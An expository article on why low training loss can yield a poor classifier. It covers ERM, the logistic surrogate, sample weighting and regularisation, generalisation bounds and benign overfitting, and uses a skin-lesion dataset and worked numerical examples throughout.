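# Why low training loss can give a poor classifier, and how regularisation helps when samples are weighted

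## Training loss, test error and sample weights

Classification is the task of assigning each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as marking an email as spam or not spam. In machine learning, a program learns the rule for doing this from examples whose classes have already been recorded. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the candidate rule with the lowest average loss on those examples, where loss measures how poorly a rule fits an example. Practitioners often modify ERM by giving some examples more weight than others and by adding a regularisation term, which favours some rules over others regardless of the examples. Whether a rule with low training loss also classifies new cases well depends on how the loss, the weights and the regularisation interact.

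### A running example

*The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of 401,059 small images, each centred on one skin lesion and cropped from whole-body photographs of 1,042 patients at seven dermatology centres. The task is to tell malignant lesions from all the others. Only 393 of the images show a cancer, and a pathology report confirms each of those. The benign labels are much less certain. The dataset labels 399,991 lesions benign without a biopsy, because a dermatologist looked at the patient and saw nothing worrying.

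A classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns a class y, which here is +1 for malignant and −1 for everything else. Most classifiers compute a score f(x), a real number that depends on parameters θ chosen during training, and return +1 when the score is above zero. The images with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary.

A loss is a number that measures how bad a score is, given the recorded label. The training loss (or empirical risk) is the average loss over the training examples. The simplest loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of mistakes. This share is called the training error when it is measured on the training examples, and the test error when it is measured on new examples from the target population, which is the population the classifier has to work on.

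People choose the target population and can leave it vague, but a test error is incomplete unless the target is stated. The patients in SLICE-3D came from practices that see people at high risk of skin cancer, while Kurtansky and colleagues hope for tools that family doctors, or patients with a phone, could use. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) argues that models predicting how cancer patients will fare have no single universal target, because each new group of patients may differ from the last.

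The test error is an average over cases nobody has seen yet, so it can only be estimated. A held-out sample gives a fair estimate only as long as nobody uses it to choose the classifier. The organisers of a 2024 competition based on SLICE-3D held out two samples with no patients in common. Teams could see their score on the public sample throughout, and a private sample of 370,704 lesions decided the prizes. Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* that 95.5% of the official submissions scored higher on the public sample than on the private one. They attribute this partly to teams that entered dozens or hundreds of versions and tuned them to the public score. The figure alone can't separate the effect of tuning from that of a private sample that happened to be harder.

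The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new examples minus the loss on the training examples. Hardt and Recht (2021) centre their account of generalisation on this gap in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Most of the theory assumes that training and new examples come from the same population. If they don't, the mismatch also changes the gap.

### From the error rate to the logistic loss

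People care about the error rate, but training almost never minimises it directly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly calculates which small change in θ would lower the loss and makes that change. This doesn't work for the error rate, because a very small change in θ usually moves no lesion across the decision boundary and so leaves the error rate the same. When a slightly larger change moves a lesion across, the error rate jumps. As Frank (2025) notes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, the derivative is zero wherever it exists. The algorithm therefore minimises a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

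Surrogates for two-class problems depend on the signed score z = y·f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The logistic loss is

ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)).

With natural logarithms, a lesion on the boundary (z = 0) has a loss of 0.69. A correct answer with z = 2 has a loss of 0.13, and a wrong one with z = −2 has a loss of 2.13. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) takes the logarithm to base 2, which makes the loss at the boundary exactly 1. The logistic loss is then at least as large as the zero-one loss for every z, so the average logistic loss is never smaller than the error rate.

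This function never reaches zero, even when the classifier is right, so the training loss can keep falling without any decision changing. The loss also varies greatly between examples. One lesion with z = −5 adds about as much to the training loss as 750 lesions with z = 5.

Minimising a surrogate loss instead of the error rate is legitimate in one sense. Frank restates a theorem of Bartlett and colleagues on when a convex (bowl-shaped) loss is consistent, meaning that driving the expected surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the expected error rate to its minimum. The condition is that the loss has a well-defined, negative slope at z = 0. The logistic loss meets it, with a slope of −1/2. But the theorem assumes access to the whole population and a search over all possible functions, which no training set or real model provides. From here on, "training loss" means the average logistic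 loss unless the text names another.

### Weights and a penalty in one objective

In the plain training loss every example counts for 1/n, where n is the number of examples. To let them count unequally, multiply the loss of example i by a sample weight w_i, which is zero or more. The weighted training loss is

L_w(θ) = Σ w_i ℓ(z_i) / Σ w_i,

where both sums run over the training examples and z_i is the signed score of example i. An example with w_i = 3 counts as though it appeared three times, and one with w_i = 0 drops out. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, use the top line only, without dividing. They insist on non-negative weights, since a negative weight would reward the model for getting an example wrong, and training tends to become unstable.

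The full objective adds a penalty:

J(θ) = L_w(θ) + λ R(θ).

Here R(θ) is the regularisation term, which depends on the parameters but not on the examples. The most common choice is the sum of the squared parameters, ‖θ‖². The regularisation parameter λ sets how much R(θ) counts relative to the weighted fit. At λ = 0 only the weighted fit counts. As λ grows, the minimising parameters get smaller and the fit gets worse, and for very large λ a linear classifier's scores all shrink towards zero. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes explicit regularisation as trading fit for simplicity, which for the squared penalty means small parameters.

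Dividing the weighted loss by Σ w_i changes the effect of a given λ. With the division, only the ratios between weights matter. Without it, multiplying every weight by ten gives the same minimiser as dividing λ by ten, so rescaling the weights changes the strength of the regularisation even if λ stays fixed. This is one reason published values of λ are hard to compare.

People who work on neural networks call the parameters "weights" and the penalty on their squared size "weight decay". Below, "weight" always means a sample weight, and θ denotes the parameters.

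### Why some examples count for more

One reason is that the sample does not match the target population. Kurtansky and colleagues note in their account of the competition that cancers are rarer still in routine clinical examinations than in their data. Suppose, for illustration, that one lesion in 5,000 is malignant where the classifier will work, against one in about 1,020 in SLICE-3D, and that cancers look the same in both places. Then a malignant training image should count for about 1,020/5,000, or 0.2, and a benign one for a hair over 1. These are importance weights. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) gives the general form,

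w(x, y) = p_target(x, y) / p_train(x, y),

where each p is the probability density of a case in the population named. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show why it works. The expected weighted loss over the training population is the integral of (p_target / p_train) · ℓ · p_train. The training density cancels, and what remains is the expected loss over the target population. They distinguish target shift, where the class frequencies change and the look of each class does not (the lesion example), from covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes and the chance of each class given the input does not.

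In practice, people often calculate the ratio by counting. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* sorts patients into risk strata and weights each patient by the stratum's share of the general population divided by its share of the training data. This requires a record of each patient's stratum. The SLICE-3D dataset can't be weighted by skin tone in this way because it doesn't record skin tone. Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out this omission in *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* and caution against using models trained on the dataset for people with darker skin.

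A rare class is a separate reason to weight samples, although people often confuse it with the need to match a target population. A classifier that labels every image in SLICE-3D "benign" has a training error of 0.098% and misses every cancer. The common remedy is to weight each class inversely to its frequency. If each malignant image gets a weight of about 1,020 and every other image a weight of 1, the two classes have equal total weight, and the weighted error of the all-benign classifier rises to 50%. The importance weight of 0.2 for the same images reproduces the frequencies of the target population, whereas the balancing weight deliberately departs from them because missed cancers matter far out of proportion to their frequency. The same remedy applies to rare groups within a class.

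Weights can also reflect doubt about a label. The doubt may have an outside source, such as a missing biopsy, but more often it comes from the training run itself. Ren and colleagues explain that methods for noisy labels give more weight to examples with a small loss, since those are more likely to be labelled correctly, and less weight to examples where the classifier disagrees with the label.

Weights can also depend on how difficult each example is. Self-paced learning starts with the easy examples and adds the hard ones later. AdaBoost, a classic method that trains a sequence of classifiers, instead concentrates each new classifier on the harder examples, and focal loss reduces the contribution of examples that the model already classifies well. These weights change as the classifier changes, whereas importance weights and class weights can be fixed before training. *LiLAW* (2025), which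 proposes an adaptive weighting scheme of this kind, notes that work in favour of upweighting hard examples has assumed clean labels.

That assumption matters because hard examples and mislabelled ones both have a high loss. Ren and colleagues call the resulting advice contradictory. Methods for noisy labels lower the weight of a high-loss example, while methods for rare classes raise it because the example probably belongs to the minority class. On data that are both noisy and unbalanced, each kind of method starts from a wrong assumption.

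A low weight is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that an example is one of many like it or that its label may be wrong. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) accurately describes reweighting as a way to reduce the influence of "noisy data or overrepresented classes", which covers both meanings. Suppose a never-biopsied image labelled benign has a weight of 0.001. If the weight comes from class balancing, the label is fine, and a classifier that answers "malignant" has made a real mistake, one that will affect patients often because there are hundreds of thousands of similar images. If the weight is low because somebody suspects a cancer that no one biopsied, "malignant" may well be correct and the record wrong. In both cases, the image adds the same amount to the weighted training loss, 0.001 times its unweighted loss.

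The way a weight was assigned hints at whether it is meant to correct for noisy labels or class imbalance. *Data Optimization in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, finds that work on noisy labels usually sets weights example by example, while work on imbalance usually sets them class by class. This is only a hint, because a single column of weights may mix both. Ren and colleagues instead set weights using a small, clean, representative validation set. They raise the weight of a training example when a step that lowers its loss also lowers the loss on the validation set. They argue that correcting a biased training set is not a well-posed problem without some definition of an unbiased test set.

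### Margin, interpolation and overfitting

A plot can show each lesion as a dot, further right the wider the lesion is and higher up the more its colour varies. Benign dots cluster at the lower left and malignant dots at the upper right, except for one malignant dot deep among the benign ones. A linear classifier draws a straight line between the clusters. A dot's margin is its distance from the line, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side, so the malignant dot among the benign ones has a negative margin.

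For a linear classifier, the margin of a point is its signed score z divided by the length of the coefficient vector. Doubling all the parameters doubles every signed score, which lowers the logistic loss for every correctly classified point, but it doesn't move the decision boundary. Dividing by the length keeps the margins unchanged too.

A classifier with a flexible enough boundary can keep the old line and also label a small region around the stray dot "malignant". It then classifies every training example correctly, so the training error is zero. This is called interpolation, which *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) defines as zero empirical loss on the sample. For the zero-one loss, that is the same as zero training error. The logistic loss can approach zero but never reach it.

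The island's effect on new lesions depends on the stray. If the stray was mislabelled or a fluke, most new lesions that land on the island will be benign, and the classifier will raise false alarms. This is overfitting, in which the boundary follows accidents of the sample and fits the training examples better at the expense of new ones. If the stray belongs to a real, rare kind of small and evenly coloured cancer, the island may be the most useful part of the boundary. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish interpolation from overfitting for a related reason. Interpolation describes the fit to the training examples, while overfitting implies bad results on new ones, and deep networks often interpolate their training data and still do well on new data.

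## When minimising training loss gives a good classifier, and when it does not

If every example has the same weight, the training loss is a plain average, and ERM picks the classifier with the lowest average. A short argument shows when that classifier will also do well on new cases. It has four premises:

- The training examples are independent draws from the target population.
- For every classifier in the class, meaning the set of candidates that training chooses from, the training loss is within ε of the true loss, which is the expected loss on the target population.
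- The loss that training minimises is the loss that matters in use.
- Training finds the classifier with the lowest training loss.

### The 2ε argument

Write L(h) for the true loss of a classifier h, and L_S(h) for its loss on the training sample S. Let ĥ be the classifier that ERM picks, and h* the one with the lowest true loss in the class. Then

L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

The first inequality holds because the training loss of ĥ is within ε of its true loss. The second holds because ĥ has the lowest training loss in the class, which includes h*. The third holds because the training loss of h* is also within ε of its true loss. If ε is 2 percentage points and the best classifier in the class has a true error of 10%, ERM returns a classifier with a true error of at most 14%.

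Only two classifiers appear in this chain. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, starts from a version without any ε, called the basic inequality:

L(ĥ) − L(h*) ≤ [L(ĥ) − L_S(ĥ)] + [L_S(h*) − L(h*)].

The excess loss of ERM is at most the sum of two sampling errors, one for ĥ and one for h*. The usual argument still requires the training loss to be close to the expected loss for every classifier in the class, because we don't know which one will be ĥ until we see the sample.

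### Why the chosen classifier looks better than it is

If we choose a classifier h before seeing the sample, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its true error L(h), because the loss on each training example has expected value L(h), and so does the average of these losses.

A fixed classifier's training loss equals its true loss on average over samples, but this no longer holds when the sample is also used to choose the classifier. Let ĥ minimise the training loss L_S, and let h* minimise the true loss L over the same class. In any sample, L_S(ĥ) is at most L_S(h*). Averaged over samples, L_S(h*) equals L(h*), because h* doesn't depend on the sample. And L(h*) is at most L(ĥ). So the training loss of ĥ is, on average, no higher than the best true loss in the class, while its true loss is no lower.

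Suppose 10,000 classifiers each assign a class to every possible image by coin flip. All of them have a true error of 50%. The chance that a given one makes at most 2 errors on 20 training examples is (1 + 20 + 190)/2²⁰, or about 0.0002, so on average about two of the 10,000 will do so. ERM picks one of these, which has a training error of 10% or less but still a true error of 50%.

All the candidates here are equally useless, so ERM's choice is no worse than any other, but its training error is misleading. If we add one useful classifier with a true error of 15%, it makes three or more mistakes on the 20 examples about 60% of the time. At least one coin-flipper makes two or fewer about 87% of the time, so in more than half of all samples ERM selects a coin-flipper instead of the only useful candidate.

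For a finite class it is easy to work out how large ε has to be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, bounds the chance that the training error of one fixed classifier misses its true error by more than ε. That chance is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With K classifiers, the chance that any of them misses is at most K times as large (the union bound). Setting the total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives

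ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ).

With K = 10,000, n = 20 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.57, which guarantees almost nothing. With 10,000 examples, ε falls to 0.025. Halving ε takes four times as many examples. The number of candidate classifiers matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm, so a hundred times as many would raise ε only from 0.025 to 0.030.

Lampert's lecture course *Statistical Machine Learning* (2018) shows the same effect with curves instead of classifiers. The best-fitting polynomial of degree 2 has a training loss of 8.44 and a true loss of 14.64. At degree 7 these fall to 0.02 and 0.39. At degree 12 the training loss is 0.00, but the true loss is 102.49. The high training loss at degree 2 is a sign that polynomials of that degree are too simple, but the training loss at degree 12 gives no sign of a problem, because it is slightly lower than at degree 7.

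### What happens when a premise fails

Training error can be very far from true error if the class of functions has no limits. For example, a memoriser could store all of SLICE-3D in a table, return the recorded label for any image in the table, and answer "benign" for any other. Its training error would be zero (as long as no image appears twice with different labels), but it would miss every new cancer. A second memoriser that answers "malignant" for every unseen image would also have zero training error, and its true error would be about 99.9% if new images have the same mix of classes. ERM over all possible functions can return either of them instead of a good classifier, because both minimise training error.

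Most useful classes are infinite, so we can't measure their flexibility by counting the classifiers in them. The standard measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into two groups, it contains a classifier that reproduces the division. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The class of all functions on an infinite domain shatters sets of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite. The number of parameters can be a misleading measure of flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

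A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size at which, for any population, all its classifiers have training errors within ε of their true errors with probability at least 1 − δ. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the VC dimension is d, the ε in the 2ε argument shrinks roughly like √(d/n). A smaller class gives a smaller ε but may have a worse h*, as with the polynomials of degree 2.

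Label noise need not invalidate the 2ε argument. If lesions that look identical sometimes belong to different classes, even the best classifier makes mistakes, but the argument still holds because it compares ĥ only with h*. Recording errors, by contrast, change the training labels but not the patients' true classes. Suppose each label flips with the same probability q whatever the image. A classifier with true error e then has an expected error of q + (1 − 2q)e on the recorded labels. With q at 20%, true errors of 5% and 10% become 23% and 26%. The better classifier still has the lower error, but the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, so ERM needs more data to tell the two apart.

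Label errors that run in one direction are worse. Suppose 60% of lesions with a certain look are malignant, but half of those cancers were never biopsied and were labelled "benign". Only 30% of such lesions are then labelled "malignant". The more data of this kind ERM has, the more certain it is to classify all of these lesions as benign, which is wrong for 60% of them.

The same applies to any mismatch between the training population and the target population. If the true losses in the two populations differ by at most Δ for every classifier, the bound becomes 2ε + 2Δ, and only ε shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose classifier A has an error of 2% on common lesions and 30% on an unusual kind, while B has an error of 5% on both. If 5% of the training lesions are unusual, A has an overall error of 3.4%, which is lower than B's. In a clinic where 40% are unusual, A's error is 13.2% and B's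 is still 5%. Importance weights can correct for this mismatch in principle, but wrong weights introduce other errors.

ERM with a surrogate loss can also give a poor classifier. Suppose the scores are f(x) = θx, with a single parameter θ, and there are ten examples, nine with y·x = 1 and one with y·x = −20. Any positive θ classifies nine of the ten correctly. But at θ = 0 the slope of the total logistic loss is −½ × (9 − 20) = 5.5, so the loss falls as θ drops below zero. Its minimum is at about θ = −0.06, where the classifier gets nine of the ten wrong, because the example with y·x = −20 outweighs the other nine. More data with the same mix would not move the minimum. A richer class of functions would help, because the consistency of the logistic loss assumes minimisation over all possible functions.

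Not reaching the minimum is the mildest of these failures. If training stops with a loss τ above the minimum, the bound becomes 2ε + τ. For a linear classifier the logistic loss is convex, so gradient descent can make τ arbitrarily small. Neural networks have no such guarantee in general, but in practice they often reach zero training error.

### Where other learners beat ERM

Even when all four premises hold, ERM is not always the best way to use the data. If some classifier in a class of VC dimension d makes no mistakes, the worst-case error of ERM on n examples is of order (d/n)·log(n/d). Other learners achieve d/n, as Hanneke and Xu (2024) recount in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, but the extra logarithm is unavoidable for ERM in general. The better learners can return a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote among several of its members. With d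 = 10 and n = 10,000, the logarithm is about 7, so the increase in error is significant but not disastrous.

If no classifier in the class is perfect, the worst-case excess error of ERM is of order √(d/n), and no learner improves on that order. However, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) cites recent work showing that ERM is suboptimal once the analysis accounts for the best error in the class.

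Worst-case rates allow the hardest population to change with the sample size, but in practice the population stays fixed as the sample grows. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) therefore study how fast the error falls for each fixed population, with constants that may depend on that population. They assume that the class contains classifiers with errors arbitrarily close to zero and exclude a few trivial classes. They then prove that the best learner has one of only three rates: exponential, like e⁻ⁿ; linear, like 1/n; or arbitrarily slow. They also construct a class that some learner learns exponentially fast but on which ERM can be arbitrarily slow.

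The construction divides the domain into blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 points and so on. Each classifier in the class labels at least half of one block positive and everything else negative. Suppose every case is actually negative. A sensible learner predicts "negative" everywhere until it receives a positive example. If it receives one, that example identifies the block, which leaves only finitely many classifiers, so learning is exponentially fast.

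ERM can't return the all-negative classifier, because it is not in the class. It must return a classifier that labels half of some block positive, and the only constraint is that this classifier agrees with the sample. A bad version of ERM picks a block that has high probability but so many points that the sample has missed at least half of them, and it labels an unseen half positive. Bousquet and colleagues choose the blocks and their probabilities so that the error shrinks more slowly than any rate fixed in advance.

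In their two papers, Hanneke and Xu work out which rates ERM can have for a fixed population. There are four possible rates if classifiers can have zero error or get arbitrarily close to it, and three in general. The table gives an example of each, next to the rate of the best learner.

| Class | Best learner, perfect classifier exists | ERM, perfect classifier exists | ERM in general |
|---|---|---|---|
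| Finitely many classifiers | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n | faster than 1/√n |
| Single points on the whole numbers | e⁻ⁿ | log(n)/n | faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VC dimension | depends on the class | arbitrarily slow or worse | arbitrarily slow or worse |

A threshold classifier labels every number from t upwards positive. If all cases are actually negative, ERM must put t above the largest number in the sample. At worst it puts t just above that number and mislabels all larger numbers, which have a total probability of about 1/n. A single-point classifier labels one number positive, and at worst ERM picks the most probable number missing from the sample. For some distributions, that number has a probability of about log(n)/n. "Faster than 1/√n" means that the excess error eventually falls below any fixed multiple of 1/√n, and that no better rate holds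 for every population.

All these rates describe the worst version of ERM, which picks the worst classifier among those with the lowest training loss. A particular training method may choose much better. This matters a great deal for neural networks, where many classifiers typically tie for the lowest loss.

### Networks that fit random labels

The main objection to the classical account comes from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels no longer had any connection to the images. They then trained standard image networks on this data with the same settings as for the true labels.

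One of these was a small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters. It matched the labels of 100% of the training images, whether the labels were true or random. On test images it was right 85.75% of the time after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels but classified only 0.11% of the test images correctly, compared with 59.80% after training on true labels. These runs used no explicit regularisation.

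Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a share of the CIFAR10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew. So the networks could still learn the remaining signal while memorising the random labels.

The two Inception runs on CIFAR10 used the same function class and sample size, but the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Any bound that depends only on the class and the sample size must therefore allow for a gap of about 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 with true labels. Rademacher complexity, another standard measure of flexibility, is defined as how well a class can fit random labels on average, so it must be close to its maximum for these networks.

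Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment undermines the defence that gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what a network could express. If that part were simple in the classical sense, training on random labels would have ended with a high training error, but the same procedure fitted them almost perfectly. This argument does not apply to bounds that take the data into account, such as those based on margins, but they too are typically vacuous for networks that fit everything.

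Explicit regularisation did not explain the difference either. On CIFAR10 with true labels, weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%, and random cropping of the images, without weight decay, raised it to 89.31%. On ImageNet, all the regularisers together raised accuracy by about 18 points. But with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. They used penalties of the usual strength, so the experiment does not show what a much stronger one would do.

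None of this contradicts the 2ε argument, which shows that ERM works if all training losses are close to the true ones but does not cover the case where they aren't. A guarantee for every possible population requires a finite VC dimension, but ERM can succeed without one on the single population that supplies the photographs.

An example in Hanneke and Xu's 2024 paper shows that ERM can succeed even when training error is far from true error. The inputs are numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each classifier labels some finite set of numbers positive and all others negative. Suppose every true label is negative. A classifier that labels exactly the training points positive has a training error of 100%, but its true error is zero because a new number almost surely falls outside any finite set. ERM still succeeds, since every classifier in the class has a true error of zero. ERM can fail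 if we add the all-positive classifier to the class and suppose instead that every true label is positive. It may then return the classifier that labels only the training points positive, which fits the sample perfectly but is wrong on almost every new input.

### When fitting noise does no harm

When labels are noisy, a classifier that fits every training label cannot have a training error close to its test error. If the best possible test error is 15%, the gap between the two is at least 15 percentage points, however large the sample. But the classifier's test error could still be 15.1%, which is nearly as good as possible, so the size of the gap alone is not enough to tell whether fitting the noise has done any harm.

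Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compares five learners on an artificial task built to show this. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features. The labels are noisy, and the best possible error is 15%. All five learners fit 4,096 training examples almost perfectly, with a training error of 0.1%. Their test errors above the unavoidable 15% were very different:

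| Learner | How it predicts | Excess test error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | table for known inputs, majority vote for new ones | 0.1 |
| Random forest | average of many decision trees | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | sum of many small trees, each correcting the last | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | label of the closest training example | 12.5 |
| Full-depth decision tree | one tree, grown until it fits everything | 13.1 |

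The winner is the earlier memoriser with a better default. For an unseen input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature, so a single wrong label hardly ever changes the answer. The table still contains all the memorised noise, but it covers fewer than 1% of the 524,288 possible inputs, so the noise almost never affects a prediction. Nikolaou built this learner for the purpose and specified which feature it should use, so it proves only that harmless interpolation is possible. The random forest is better evidence because it had no such help.

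In Nikolaou's analysis, the five differ in how much the prediction for a new input depends on which noisy sample the learner saw. A nearest-neighbour rule copies a single label, along with any noise in it, whereas averaging over many trees reduces the effect of noise in any one label. Nikolaou proves that the excess error is small if this dependence is small and the typical prediction is the right one.

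Researchers call overfitting benign if the test error approaches the best possible value as the sample grows, even though the classifier fits every noisy label. They call it tempered if the error stays above that value by an amount proportional to the noise. Nearest neighbour is a tempered case, since with plenty of data its error is at most twice the best possible. With 1% noise, that is at most about 2%, which many users would accept. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) points out that catastrophic overfitting is much worse because performance collapses even with very little noise.

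High dimension is one condition that favours the benign case. A linear classifier with far more features than examples can fit the noisy labels using spare directions that have little effect on its predictions for new examples. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) describes results in which the test error approaches the noise rate, though earlier proofs covered only rather special settings. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, finds that even adding an intercept, so that the boundary need not pass through the origin, brings extra constraints. These are strongest when there is label noise and can raise the dimension required.

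In a fixed, modest number of dimensions, choosing a smooth function does not prevent harmful overfitting. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) study functions that pass through every noisy data point and are nearly as smooth as such functions can be. The setting is mainly regression, where the label is a number. They prove that, for a range of smoothness measures, the excess error stays above a positive constant however large the sample.

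A smooth function that passes through a wrong value at a noisy point has to stay near that value for some distance around the point. As the sample size n grows, each of these regions shrinks to a volume of about 1/n, but the number of noisy points grows in proportion to n, so the total volume stays about the same.

So whether interpolation is harmless depends on the data and on which of the many perfect fits the training method finds. Gradient descent tends towards fits with large margins. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero finds the perfect fit whose parameters have the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues warn that a small norm does not reliably predict a low test error. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, their smallest-norm perfect fit had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a preprocessing step, the norm rose to 390 but the error halved.

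### Structural risk minimisation

The classical remedy for overfitting is to make flexibility count against a classifier. Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out structural risk minimisation in 1974. It starts from a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, usually each containing the one before, such as polynomials of increasing degree. Each class has a finite VC dimension and therefore its own ε, which is larger for richer classes. The rule is to choose the classifier h that minimises

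L_S(h) + ε_i(h),

where i(h) is the first class in the sequence that contains h. The sum is an upper bound on the true loss, so the rule picks the classifier with the best guarantee. ERM does the same within a single class, where ε is a constant and drops out.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and three classes containing 100, 10⁶ and 10³⁰ classifiers, whose lowest training errors are 15%, 10% and 5% respectively. With an overall failure probability of 5%, split equally between the classes, the finite-class formula gives ε as 6.9, 9.6 and 19.2 percentage points. Adding ε to the training error gives guaranteed upper bounds on the true error of 21.9%, 19.6% and 24.2%. ERM over all three classes would choose the classifier with 5% training error, while structural risk minimisation chooses the one with 10% because its bound is lowest.

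The sequence of classes may be infinite, and their union may have infinite VC dimension. The rule can still work, because it uses a rich class only when the sample is large enough to justify it. Bousquet and colleagues note that this technique yields learners whose error approaches the best possible for every population, though not at any fixed rate.

In practice hardly anyone computes ε_i. The bounds are loose because they cover the worst possible population, and the VC dimension of a neural network is hard to determine. The penalty λR(θ) serves a similar purpose more crudely. Limiting ‖θ‖² to 1, then 2, then 3 also produces a sequence of growing classes, and λ determines how much the training loss must fall to justify moving to a larger one.

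Both methods aim for a point between underfitting and overfitting, assuming that test error first falls and then rises as the class grows. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that this pattern is incomplete. In several kinds of model, including neural networks, test error rose until the class was just large enough to fit every training example, then fell again as the class grew further, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

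## What a low weighted training loss can hide

With unequal weights, a training loss can be far too low even if the sample is huge and the class of classifiers is small. Write L(h) for the loss of a classifier h on the target population and L_w(h) for its weighted training loss. Let L̄_w(h) be the value that L_w(h) approaches if the sample keeps growing and the same rule assigns the weights. Then

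L(h) − L_w(h) = [L(h) − L̄_w(h)] + [L̄_w(h) − L_w(h)].

The left bracket is the weighting error, which arises if the weighted data represent a different population from the target. The right bracket is the sampling error, which arises because the sample is finite. More data of the same kind reduce the sampling error but not the weighting error.

A penalty can reduce the sampling error. ERM tends to pick a classifier whose training loss is low partly by chance, and a penalty reduces the effect of chance by restricting the choice of classifiers. But R(θ) depends only on the parameters, not on the target population, so a given classifier has the same weighting error at every λ. Changing λ may lead training to a different classifier that happens to have a smaller weighting error, but the objective does not favour classifiers on that basis.

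In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) prove a related result for data that change over time, bounding the excess loss by the sum of a learning error and a drift error. The drift error is the distance between the best predictor for the weighted past and the best predictor for the next case. Both predictors are chosen from all functions, so restricting the class of models does not change the drift error.

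### One set of mistakes, four pairs of error rates

Suppose a training set has 900 examples of weight 1 and 100 of weight 0.05. Classifier P disagrees with the recorded label on 9 of the 900 and on 80 of the 100. Classifier Q disagrees on 27 of the 900 and on 5 of the 100. Suppose also that both classifiers have exactly these rates of disagreement in the population, so that there is no sampling error.

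The weights add up to 905. P's mistakes have a total weight of 9 + 80 × 0.05 = 13, so its weighted error is 1.4%. Q's mistakes have a total weight of 27.25, or 3.0%. ERM therefore picks P. The table shows how good that choice is under four assumptions about the target and the labels.

| What is true | Error of P | Error of Q |
|---|---|---|
| The weights describe the target | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| The target has the same mix as the training set | 8.9% | 3.2% |
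| Half of the target cases are of the low-weight kind | 40.5% | 4.0% |
| Same mix as the training set, but 80 low-weight labels are wrong | 0.9% | 10.2% |

The first three rows differ only in how common the low-weight kind of case is. P misclassifies 80% of these cases and 1% of the others, while Q misclassifies 5% and 3%. The two classifiers have equal error if the low-weight kind makes up 2.6% of the target, and Q is better above that. Low-weight cases make up 10% of the training set but only 5/905, or about 0.6%, of its total weight. ERM would have selected Q if their weight had been above 0.24 instead of 0.05.

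In the last row, 80 of the 100 low-weight labels are wrong, and P disagrees with exactly those 80. P is therefore right on all 100 low-weight examples, and its only mistakes are 9 on the other examples. Q disagrees with 5 of the low-weight labels, all of them wrong, but agrees with the other 75 wrong labels. With its 27 mistakes on the other examples, Q makes 102 mistakes in 1,000.

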